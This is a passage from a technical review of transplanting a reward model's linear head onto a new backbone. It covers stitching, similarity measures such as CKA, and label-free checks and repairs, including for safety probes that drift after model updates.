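Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, examined what label-trained stitches feed into the receiver. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and stitched every pair of layers within each network and between networks of the same type. The best substitute for a layer's output should be that same output within one network, and the output of the layer at the same depth when the stitch joins two copies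 trained from different random starts. The table shows how often the most accurate stitch used the expected layer.

| Expected best match | Network | Task-loss matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same layer | ResNet | 63.8% | 100% |
| The same layer | Transformer | 24.2% | 100% |
| Same depth, other network | ResNet | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Same depth, other network | Transformer | 10.0% | 11.9% |

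Direct matching passes the easier check, but on the harder one it does barely better than guessing for transformers, the architecture that language models use. The transformers had twelve layers, so guessing would be right 8.3 per cent of the time.

To find out why task-loss matching failed, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal hidden states from those caused by unfamiliar images, then applied the detectors to the stitched states. After task-loss matching, the detectors could often separate stitched states from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. This happened for some layers stitched to themselves, although training had started from a map that changed nothing. With direct matching, stitches that gave high accuracy also produced normal-looking states.

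The rank-one stitch in the derivation is an extreme example because it places every response on a single line through the old hidden-state space. A linear head still gives the score $u \cdot h$, so these unusual hidden states do no extra harm. If the developer has also kept some upper layers of the old backbone, those layers now receive inputs unlike any in their training, and good test-set accuracy is a poor guide to how they will behave on other inputs.

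Grant (2025) explains in *Model Alignment Search* that a stitch needs to produce only a few hidden states sufficient for the right output, so it can leave out most of the receiver's natural variation. It can also use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's own output. For example, a chatbot could encode some feature of a response without using it, and a stitched head could base its score on that feature.

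Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are *not* compatible. This is especially clear for a reward head, because if a well-trained stitch with plenty of labels can't predict preferences, no linear head on that backbone can.

### Training on inputs that the new backbone treats as the same

Direct matching removes the influence of the labels, but the choice of texts can still mislead. If correctness and length always go together in the texts used for matching, a backbone that encodes only length can reproduce the part of the old hidden state that records correctness.

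*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) found this problem in image classifiers. The researchers trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with planted coloured pixels that revealed the category, and joined it to a network trained on the ordinary images. With every standard objective, including direct matching, the joined network agreed closely with the receiver when the cut was at a late enough layer. Yet the pixel-trained network did little better than guessing on images without the planted pixels.

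Their remedy tests whether the two networks treat the same inputs as equivalent. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps, until the sender gives the result $x'$ nearly the same hidden state as $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert h_S(x') - h_S(x) \rVert}{\lVert h_S(x) \rVert} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They train the stitching layer on these new images, using the receiver's own output or hidden states for $x'$ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

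Suppose the sender is a new backbone that encodes only length, and the receiver is an old reward model that scores correctness. For a long correct answer, the search could find a long wrong answer with the same hidden state. The old reward model gives the wrong answer a low score, so the stitch learns to give that hidden state a low score, and wrongly gives the correct answer a low score too. If the new backbone also encoded correctness, the search could not have produced this pair. More generally, if two responses have the same hidden state in the new backbone but different scores under the old model, no stitch of any kind can reproduce both scores.

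The targets have to come from the receiver. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the true labels instead, the method behaved like ordinary stitching, because $x'$ gets the label of $x$ however the receiver responds to $x'$.

When the stitch was trained to match the receiver's outputs or states, agreement between the pixel-trained network and the ordinary one soon fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Agreement fell much less between networks that differed only in their random start. In another test, the planted pixels appeared only while the stitch was being trained and tested, so neither network had seen them before. Ordinary stitches learned to exploit the pixels under every objective the researchers used. The new procedure greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing, although some remained in transformers when the stitch matched only the receiver's outputs.

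The method takes 10 million optimisation steps, 200 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and must be repeated for each different sender or cut. The researchers judged it impractical to repeat the search for the cropped and flipped copies that normally enlarge the training set. The method also failed one basic check. When they joined a larger vision transformer to itself and matched only its outputs, training did not find the trivial solution of leaving the hidden states unchanged, so a low result can mean that training went wrong.

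All these tests used image classifiers. They would be harder to do with text, because a search can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word.

### What a successful stitch establishes

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give a precise answer in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, using usable information. A hidden state may contain information about a label that a limited predictor can't extract. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract, measured by how much the hidden state lowers their best achievable cross-entropy loss.

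Let $g$ be the receiver's fixed upper part, $L$ the cross-entropy loss and $Y$ the label. The family contains $g$ itself and every combination of $g$ with an allowed stitch $s$. The usable information about $Y$ that the receiver's hidden state $h_R$ adds to the sender's $h_S$ is then

$$I(h_R \to Y \mid h_S) = \max\Big(0,\; \min_s L\big(g(s(h_S))\big) - L\big(g(h_R)\big)\Big).$$

This is the stitching penalty that Bansal and colleagues defined, with negative values counted as zero. For a reward head and an unrestricted affine stitch, the minimum is the loss of the best refit head. A penalty of zero therefore means that a refit head on the new backbone can predict these labels, on this kind of text, at least as well as the old reward model did. That is a fact about the new backbone and the labels, and it doesn't depend on what the old weights used to measure.

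Almudévar and Ortega also make a stronger claim, for optimal heads and stitches of unlimited power. They argue that if stitching succeeds in both directions, each representation contains all the information about the label that the other has. They infer this from the fact that both representations leave the same uncertainty about the label, but two representations can do that while containing different information about it. For example, two reward models might each judge 90 per cent of pairs correctly, with independent errors. If each model's verdict is treated as its representation, either verdict can replace the other without any increase in loss, so stitching succeeds both ways. But the two models disagree on 18 per cent of pairs, and someone who knew both verdicts could predict the label better than someone who knew only one.

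Their comparison of coarse and fine tasks is more useful here. If two networks are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are also interchangeable for any simpler task that follows from it, but the reverse does not hold. In tests on images sorted into 100 categories and 20 broader groups, similarity was almost always at least as high on the broad task as on the detailed one. Predicting a preference label is about as coarse as a task can be, since each pair has only two possible answers. Matching the old model's numerical scores is more demanding, and matching its full hidden states is more demanding still.

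The experiments fit this ordering. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models, none of them transformers, the joined network nearly always had high accuracy when the hidden states were reconstructed almost exactly, but it often had high accuracy without a good reconstruction too.

### Closely related language models

The random noise and birdsong examples are relevant even to two language models from the same family when the stitch is trained on labels. The derivation does not depend on how the backbones are related, so the accuracy of such a stitch is uninformative about the old head even when they are closely related. The coloured digits aren't especially artificial, since preference data contains many features that tend to occur together.

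The critics' cases are much weaker evidence when applied to direct matching. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to a wide range of web text and chose which layers to join by how strongly their hidden states correlated, without using any probe labels. Random vectors with no connection to the text could not have passed their test, because the best linear map from such vectors would predict the same average state for every token. A map that carried only one shortcut would have made next-token prediction far worse than it was. An old probe then worked on the larger Pythia model without retraining, which is good evidence that the two models encode the probed property in linearly related ways.

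That evidence covers pairs of models trained on the same data and properties they had already learned in pretraining. The failures on code and other languages show that a map can work well on average and still lose a particular property. The stitched image reward model in the previous section also avoids part of the objection, because its training targets came from the original reward model rather than from preference labels, but its developers retrained some of the layers they kept.

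Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test on a reward head. The test would fit the map by direct matching on ordinary responses, keep $w$ fixed, and compare the old and new scores on pairs where the correct answer is shorter. If the backbone had passed on only length, the incorrect answer would score higher in those pairs.

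## What representation-similarity scores say about a fixed head

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and related measures compare two sets of hidden states without labels, a head or a stitching layer, so a developer could compute them soon after changing a backbone. Because their formulas don't include the head's weights $w$, neither a high score, such as 0.98, nor a low one is enough to establish whether the head still works.

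### Three common measures

Let the rows of $H_0$ be the old hidden states of $n$ texts and the rows of $H$ the new ones, with each column's average subtracted. Linear CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks, is

$$\text{CKA}(H, H_0) = \frac{\lVert H^{\top} H_0 \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top} H \rVert_F \; \lVert H_0^{\top} H_0 \rVert_F},$$

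where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high when pairs of texts that lie close together in one backbone also lie close together in the other. The two backbones' vectors can have different lengths.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of new coordinates and the weighted sum of old coordinates that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is an average of these correlations. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating the new hidden states $H$ to fit the old ones $H_0$ as closely as possible, $\min_Q \lVert HQ - H_0 \rVert_F$.

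| Measure | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotating, reflecting or reordering the coordinates; multiplying everything by one number; adding one vector to every hidden state |
| CCA | All of these, and any other invertible linear map |
| Procrustes distance | Rotating, reflecting or reordering; also scaling and shifting, if the hidden states are first centred and divided by their overall size |

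Of these changes, only scaling by a positive number and adding a shared vector are sure to preserve a fixed head's rankings. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) also report, in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that CCA treats any two full-rank sets of hidden states as equivalent if the vectors have more coordinates than there are texts. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 responses, CCA would give almost any two backbones a perfect score.

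### Identical geometry, different scores

Take four responses to one prompt, with two coordinates for quality and style: $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The head $w = (1, 0)$ scores them 2, 2, −2 and −2. Now let a new backbone rotate every hidden state by 90 degrees, which turns $(q, s)$ into $(-s, q)$. The matrices in the formula become

$$H_0^{\top}H_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H^{\top}H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H^{\top}H_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 16 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

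The numerator is $16 + 256 = 272$, and the denominator is $\sqrt{272} \times \sqrt{272}$, so CKA is exactly 1. The old head now gives scores of −1, 1, −1 and 1, which measure style with the sign reversed and have zero correlation with the old scores.

### Identical scores, different geometry

Suppose the new backbone adds 10 to the style coordinate of the second and third responses, with no rotation. The head doesn't use that coordinate, so all four scores stay the same, but CKA falls to 0.16.

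Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version. Leave a share $\rho$ of the texts where they are and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and altered hidden states approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of the unmoved } h \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert h \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{d},$$

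where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the original hidden states vary. In the example, the two unmoved responses average to zero, so CKA would approach zero if the shift kept growing. The next layer can ignore the shift completely if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also show that the shift can preserve a linear classifier's boundary and margins exactly while CKA collapses.

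A single outlier can be enough. With 10,000 texts, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that originally had average length, the limit is about 0.001. RMSNorm prevents this extreme case just before a reward head because it bounds the length of the vectors there, but vectors taken between earlier layers have no such bound.

Training can also lower CKA without changing a model's outputs much. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another, in the hope that they would learn different features. Their CKA fell, but their outputs remained very similar.

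### What a high score supports

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain CKA in terms of readouts. Give every text a random target value, and fit one linear readout to each backbone to predict the targets. Call the readouts' weights $v_z$ and $w_z$. If the targets are uncorrelated across texts and have equal variance, and the fit penalises only the size of the weights, then

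$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Hv_z) \cdot (H_0 w_z)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert Hv_z \rVert^2 \; \mathbb{E}\lVert H_0w_z \rVert^2}}.$$

If two backbones have a high CKA, readouts fitted separately to each, as a refit head would be, would give similar outputs on average over random targets. A high CKA does not show how a readout fitted to one backbone would behave on the other.

Even for a refit head, the average can hide a failure on the target that matters. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share. CKA also gives far more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. Suppose quality and style are uncorrelated, and style has ten times the standard deviation of quality. If a new backbone deletes quality, CKA is still above 0.9999, but no head, old or refit, can recover quality from the new hidden states. Joint training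 makes this less likely for a reward head on its own backbone.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a guarantee for stitched networks. Let $R$ be the receiver's own squared error on the task, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of its hidden states from the sender's. Suppose the stitching layer is linear, and the receiver's output can change by at most $\kappa$ times the distance its input moves. Their bound then rearranges to

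$$\text{stitched error} \le \big(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2.$$

The proof uses the stitching layer that direct matching would find, so the bound holds without fitting anything to labels. For a reward head, $\kappa$ is the length of $w$. The bound requires squared error, so it does not apply to the Bradley–Terry loss, but a developer can use squared error with the old model's scores as the target. Then $R = 0$, and the stitched score's mean squared error against those scores is at most $\lVert w \rVert^2 \varepsilon$.

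If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 3, the old hidden states have a total variance of 100 and the map captures 99 per cent of it, then $\varepsilon = 1$ and the typical score error is at most 3 units. The error reaches 3 only if all the remaining variance lies along $w$.

Although Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound by kernel alignment, $\varepsilon$ is not a function of CKA. CKA weights each pair of directions by the variance in both backbones, while $\varepsilon$ uses only the receiver's variances. They also note that close alignment implies easy stitching, but not the reverse. The guarantee doesn't cover a head moved without a stitching layer. After the 90-degree rotation, $\varepsilon$ is zero and a stitched head would work perfectly, but the unstitched head reads style.

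### How the measures did in tests

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether similarity measures respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. In one test on the last layer of BERT, an older language model, they deleted principal components (the directions of variation in the hidden states), starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

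CKA didn't reach that point until they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50). Procrustes distance detected the change when about 85 per cent of the components had been deleted and probe accuracy was 70 per cent. PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, detected it when about 55 per cent had been deleted and accuracy was 75 per cent.

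PWCCA had the opposite fault. When two BERT models differed only in their random initialization, it rated their seventh layers as less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer of the same model.

Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance predicted differences in accuracy. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is perfect. The first two rows are for linear probes, and the others are for whole models on unfamiliar kinds of text.

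| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

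The measures were good at detecting large differences between layers but poor at distinguishing models that had the same design and training data but generalised differently. Changing a reward model's backbone could easily produce a difference of the second kind, where scores look normal on familiar text but are wrong on unfamiliar text.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and broader benchmark, also found no reliable measure. It ran 24 measures through six tests. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs, but it did poorly on some of the language-model tests. Among BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, though its correlation with differences in individual predictions was 0.48. Another test planted shortcuts in the training data and checked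 whether each measure could group models by how reliable those shortcuts were. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 0.38 for the language models and 1.00 for one set of image models. The low score is a particular concern for reward models because length is a common shortcut in preference data.

### Reward models that stayed close to their base

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* is one of the few papers to apply CKA and CCA to reward models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preference judgements of a 1-billion-parameter one, then tested it on preference datasets it had not been trained on. They suspected that this training made the larger model fit quirks of the training set. To limit this, they added a penalty, ANCHOR, equal to $\lambda$ times the average squared distance between the model's final-layer states and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained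 model.

They then used CKA and CCA to measure how far each trained backbone had moved from the original at different layers. The backbones moved most in the middle and final layers, which are nearest the head, and the penalty generally reduced this movement. The table shows the percentage of pairs each version ranked correctly after training on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

| Penalty | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
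|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 76.6 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 76.7 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

The strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest to the pretrained model's, but the weakest gave the best accuracy on all three datasets. Accuracy improved when the hidden states moved somewhat and dropped when they moved too far, so a developer who picked the version with the highest CKA would have got a less accurate model. Each version had its own trained head, so this comparison doesn't test whether a head trained on one version works on another.

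Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing a fixed head. The researchers took the model trained without a penalty and scaled down its low-rank adapter, which moves the backbone's weights back towards the pretrained ones. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 75.4 per cent with the adapter at 75 per cent of full strength, 56.8 per cent at half strength and 52.0 per cent at a quarter, barely better than guessing. The paper mentions scaling only the adapter, so the head probably kept its trained weights. The researchers did not refit a head to these weakened backbones, so the fall could reflect lost information as well as a mismatched head. Either way, the relevant measure for a transplanted head is the new backbone's similarity to the one the head was trained on, not to the pretrained model.

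### Measures that include the head

Including $w$ in the comparison avoids most of these problems. The measures below follow from the algebra of a linear head, but nobody seems to have tested them systematically on transplanted reward heads. The first two need the original model but no labels. Both are computed after subtracting each prompt's average from the scores, as in the one-step form of EPIC.

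One measure is the share of the old scores' variance that the new scores explain, which is the squared correlation between $w \cdot h$ and $w \cdot h'$. A head whose scores had all reversed would also get 1, so the sign of the correlation needs checking. A useful second measure is the share explained by the *best* linear readout of $h'$, computed on texts that weren't used to fit that readout. If the old head explains little and the best readout explains a lot, the information is still linearly available but the old weights no longer extract it correctly. If both shares are low, a linear readout can no longer recover the old score from the new backbone. Harvey and colleagues suggest narrowing CKA in a similar way, from an average over random targets to one chosen target.

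Correlation doesn't register a change of scale, which matters in reinforcement learning. Drift along $w$ does:

$$D_w = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } w \cdot (h' - h)}{\text{standard deviation of } w \cdot h}.$$

A backbone that doubled every margin would have a perfect correlation but a $D_w$ of 1. The table gives these measures for the three examples above.

| Change | CKA | Explained by old head | Explained by best readout | $D_w$ |
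|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree rotation | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 1.12 |
| Style shifted for two responses | 0.16 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Quality deleted, style ten times as variable | >0.9999 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A third option is to refit the head on the new backbone with preference labels and compute the cosine between the old and refitted heads, which measures how closely the old weights match the direction new training would give. The raw cosine depends on the units of each coordinate, so each weight should first be multiplied by that coordinate's standard deviation. Both heads must use the new backbone's standard deviations. For example, the earlier head has weights $(1, 1)$ for correctness and tone, and the new backbone doubles correctness. If both coordinates originally had a standard deviation of 1, a refitted head would be $(0.5, 1)$. Scaling each head by its own backbone's standard deviations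 gives $(1, 1)$ for both and a cosine of 1, which hides the change. Using the new standard deviations for both gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.95.

If the coordinates are correlated with one another, as they usually are, the correlation between the two heads' scores on the same texts is a better guide than the cosine. Both measures need a baseline, because two heads trained on different samples of the same preferences will differ somewhat even on an unchanged backbone. Refitting the head twice on the original backbone, each time on a different sample, shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone.

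## Checking and repairing a transplanted head

A developer can test a transplanted head in stages, starting with tests that need only stored text and computing time, then moving to tests that need labels, training or a trusted judge.

### Comparing old and new scores

The cheapest check requires no labels. The developer runs the original reward model and the transplanted head on the same stored responses, several to each prompt, and compares four things:

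- the offset, meaning how far each prompt's average score has moved
- the scale, meaning how much the spread of scores within a prompt has grown or shrunk
- the rank correlation between old and new scores among the responses to each prompt
- the share of pairs whose order has reversed, and how large their old margins were

A change in the offset or scale of a head's scores matters even if every ranking survives. As *WildReward* (2026) points out, benchmarks of paired responses don't test whether scores for different prompts are comparable, which a single cutoff requires. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in linear probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's cutoff to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the share of harmless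 prompts flagged rose from 1.0 to 15.1 per cent, while AUC fell by only 0.006. In another case, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74 to 37 per cent, and AUC again barely changed.

Shire and Kim then searched many layers for cases where the rate of false alarms had at least doubled or halved. Duan's AUC criteria identified 2 per cent of them. An estimate based on the mean and standard deviation of the scores of stored harmless prompts identified 92 per cent, but wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the undamaged cases. Counting how many stored prompts now exceeded the cutoff did about as well.

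Comparing hidden states is a poor substitute for comparing scores. Shire and Kim found that CKA similarity between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 was at least 0.993 at every layer they tested, yet the probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts after the model changed.

### How many pairs to compare

If a share $p$ of all pairs has reversed, the chance that $n$ random pairs include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.02$ and $n = 149$,

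$$0.98^{149} \approx 0.049,$$

so 149 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reversal. The number needed is roughly $3/p$, or about 3,000 pairs for a reversal rate of 0.1 per cent. The pairs should come from different prompts, because several pairs from one prompt tend to reverse together.

A random sample can detect a concentrated failure without revealing that it is concentrated. Suppose code makes up 4 per cent of the prompts, and half of the code pairs have reversed but no others have, so the overall reversal rate is 2 per cent. A sample of 149 pairs will contain about six code pairs and three reversals, which could easily be mistaken for random errors. Drawing 149 pairs from each domain would make the pattern obvious.

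Comparing old and new scores can't show which model is right, because a reversal may be either damage or the correction the developer hoped to get from a merge.

### Labelled pairs, domain by domain

Labels can settle that question, provided the developer doesn't average the domains together. Take a test with 900 chat pairs and 100 code pairs, on which the original reward model is 80 per cent accurate in both domains. If the transplanted head gets 82 per cent of the chat pairs right and 62 per cent of the code pairs, its overall accuracy is

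$$0.9 \times 82 + 0.1 \times 62 = 80.0,$$

exactly what it was before. Someone using the head to select code would get much worse results.

Even within one domain, gains and losses can cancel out in the overall score. For ordinary language models, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* separately counts the questions that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. For a reward head, the same two counts over pairs show whether new errors have replaced old ones while the score stayed the same.

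Results by domain also help predict how the head will perform in practice. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results in best-of-n selection. Scores on the maths part of the benchmark predicted selection results in maths and coding especially well, but the benchmark was less predictive of selection results on a test of instruction following. A developer should therefore choose labelled pairs that resemble the texts the head will score.

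Accuracy in every domain can still come from a shortcut, if the better answer in the labelled pairs is usually longer or better formatted.

### Pairs in which the cues conflict

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests for such shortcuts by varying style and correctness separately. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has one right and one wrong answer in each of three styles (concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting). Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs.

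In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on Qwen3-4B that scored 69.0 per cent overall. It got 91.3 per cent of the Easy pairs right but only 41.3 per cent of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The public Skywork model, with its original head and backbone, got 89.0 per cent of the Easy pairs and 46.6 per cent of the Hard ones right. A transplanted head's score on Hard pairs therefore means little unless it is compared with the original head's score.

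A developer can also make small edits to responses and measure how the margins change. Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to alter the formatting, wording or tone of the preferred response while keeping its content, and left the other response unchanged. They recorded how far the margin moved and whether the preference flipped. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes two simpler tests. One is to plot average reward against response length, and the other is to measure accuracy after adding a prefix associated with sycophancy to some answers.

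The size of each feature's effect on the score shows whether a head still weighs features in the same proportions. Accuracy can stay high even when those proportions change. Suppose the original head subtracts 3 points for an invented citation and 1 for a curt tone, and the transplanted head subtracts 1.5 for each. Both heads rank a flawless answer above an answer with either flaw. But given a curt answer with no invented citations and a polite answer with one, the original head scores the curt answer 2 points higher, while the transplanted head scores both the same.

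Edits rarely change only the intended attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that they can also change features that accompany it. For example, adding a missing caveat makes an answer longer. Including pairs that differ only in length helps separate the effect of the caveat from the effect of length. The method also covers only the features that someone thought to test.

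### Comparing with a refit head

If the transplanted head does badly, a refit head can help locate the fault. The developer freezes the new backbone, trains a new linear head on labelled preference pairs and tests both heads on other pairs. The table gives invented accuracies for a case where the original reward model scored 76 per cent.

| Old head on new backbone | Refit head | Likely explanation |
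|---|---|---|
| 66 | 77 | The information is there, but the old weights combine it wrongly |
| 66 | 67 | The new backbone doesn't provide the information in linear form |
| 75 | 84 | The old head still works but misses what the new backbone adds |

Sometimes the comparison shows that the weights need no repair. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on the updated models, AUC typically changed by about 0.002. The old weights still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and only the cutoff needed correcting.

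A refit head learns from the same kind of labels as the original, so it may learn the same shortcuts and should also be tested on the conflicting pairs. Even if the refit head does well, that does not show that the old head measures the same property, for the same reasons that apply to a stitch trained on labels.

### Letting selection find the errors

The last check tests the transplanted head as it would be used in practice. The developer runs best-of-n selection with it and asks a trusted judge to grade the winners. The judge should also grade the original model's winners, without knowing which model chose which answers. When an answer can be checked by running it, as with code, that is better than relying on a judge's opinion.

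Random pairs are a weak test of this use because selection depends on the very top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this by giving each response a position $u$ between 0 and 1 in the ranking for its prompt. The winner among $n$ responses has position $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, so the chance that it comes from the top 1 per cent is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

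If 1 per cent of responses fall in a region where the transplanted head is faulty, the chance that at least one of $n$ independently sampled responses falls there is 4 per cent for $n = 4$ and 47 per cent for $n = 64$. A random pair contains such a response only 2 per cent of the time, so the fault could spoil nearly half of the selections at $n = 64$ and hardly affect benchmark accuracy.

Such faults seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues applied 13 intact reward models to five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the top-ranked eighth of responses was correct less often than average. All six involved the same programming test. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the measure based on top-ranked responses at predicting where limiting $n$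 would help. None of these models had a transplanted head, and transplanted heads might have rarer and less predictable faults.

A reward head that works for best-of-n selection may still fail in reinforcement learning, which also depends on the scale of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n, and notes that the role of accuracy depends on how the developer uses the score.

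A chatbot in training also produces new kinds of answers, so the judge has to keep sampling them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with an answer key on 25,600 of the chatbot's own responses per training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps. An ordinary reward isn't a probability and can't be compared directly with accuracy, so the warning sign would be a reward that keeps rising while the judge's grades level off or fall.

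### Predicting which readouts will fail

A developer with many readouts and a limited budget may want to know which to check first. Duan trained predictors to estimate how much each safety monitor's AUC would change, using only information available before anyone tested it on the updated model. That information fell into four groups:

- the model, the monitor, the layer and the kind of update
- the monitor's performance on the original model, including its AUC and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy
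- signs of fragility, such as how far its AUC stood above the minimum for inclusion, and whether the update trained the subject that it monitored
- the geometry of the original probe, including the length of its weight vector, the distance between the two groups of hidden states and the margins on its training data

The competing method was a lookup table that predicts the average of past changes for, for example, the same update and layer. Duan tried eight such lookup tables and compared the best one with the best learned predictor. The results table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual changes.

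| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

Duan had set a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests as the criterion for success, and the predictors achieved that gain in three. The first group alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding everything else raised it to 0.70, mostly because of geometry. Duan found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using the predictions, rather than the comparison methods, to choose which 30 per cent of monitors and layers to retest.

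The gain for unfamiliar families may be partly an artefact. Duan counted attached adapters and merged adapters as separate families, though they damage almost exactly the same probes, so leaving one out of the training data still left a near copy in. A learned predictor could use this similarity through features that describe what the adapter trained, but a lookup table organised by family could not.

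Some of these features have direct counterparts in a reward head, such as the length of $w$ and the size of the reward margins. But Duan's predictor was trained on a grid of 2,520 tests, and nobody has a comparable record of transplanted reward heads. For now, the predictor is useful only for suggesting which transplanted heads look fragile.

### Realignment without labels

Duan also repaired outdated probes by realigning the hidden states. For each model, update and layer, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the model before and after the update, then fitted a map $A$ from the new hidden states to the old ones. The frozen probe then scored $Ah'$ instead of the new hidden state $h'$. Surgery, the correction for merged image classifiers, uses the same idea with a small nonlinear network.

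A repair succeeded if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Duan's first option was realignment, followed in order of increasing effort by recalibrating the scores, fitting a head to a few labels and retraining the probe completely. In a grid of 216 tests, 105 probes needed no repair and realignment successfully repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed the other options.

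The criterion is lenient. A probe that fell from 0.90 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71, after recovering only a tenth of its loss. The reported recoveries were much better. The personal-information probes, which accounted for 51 of the 111 repairs, had a typical AUC of 0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after the best label-free repair. The harmful-request probes had a typical AUC of 0.951 before the updates and 0.954 to 0.958 after the repair.

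Duan ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted a map after shuffling the pairs, so that each new hidden state was matched with the old state of a different prompt. With either control, the probes performed much worse than with no repair. The repair's success therefore depended on the real correspondence between the two models, and since the fit used no labels, the map could not have just learned the task.

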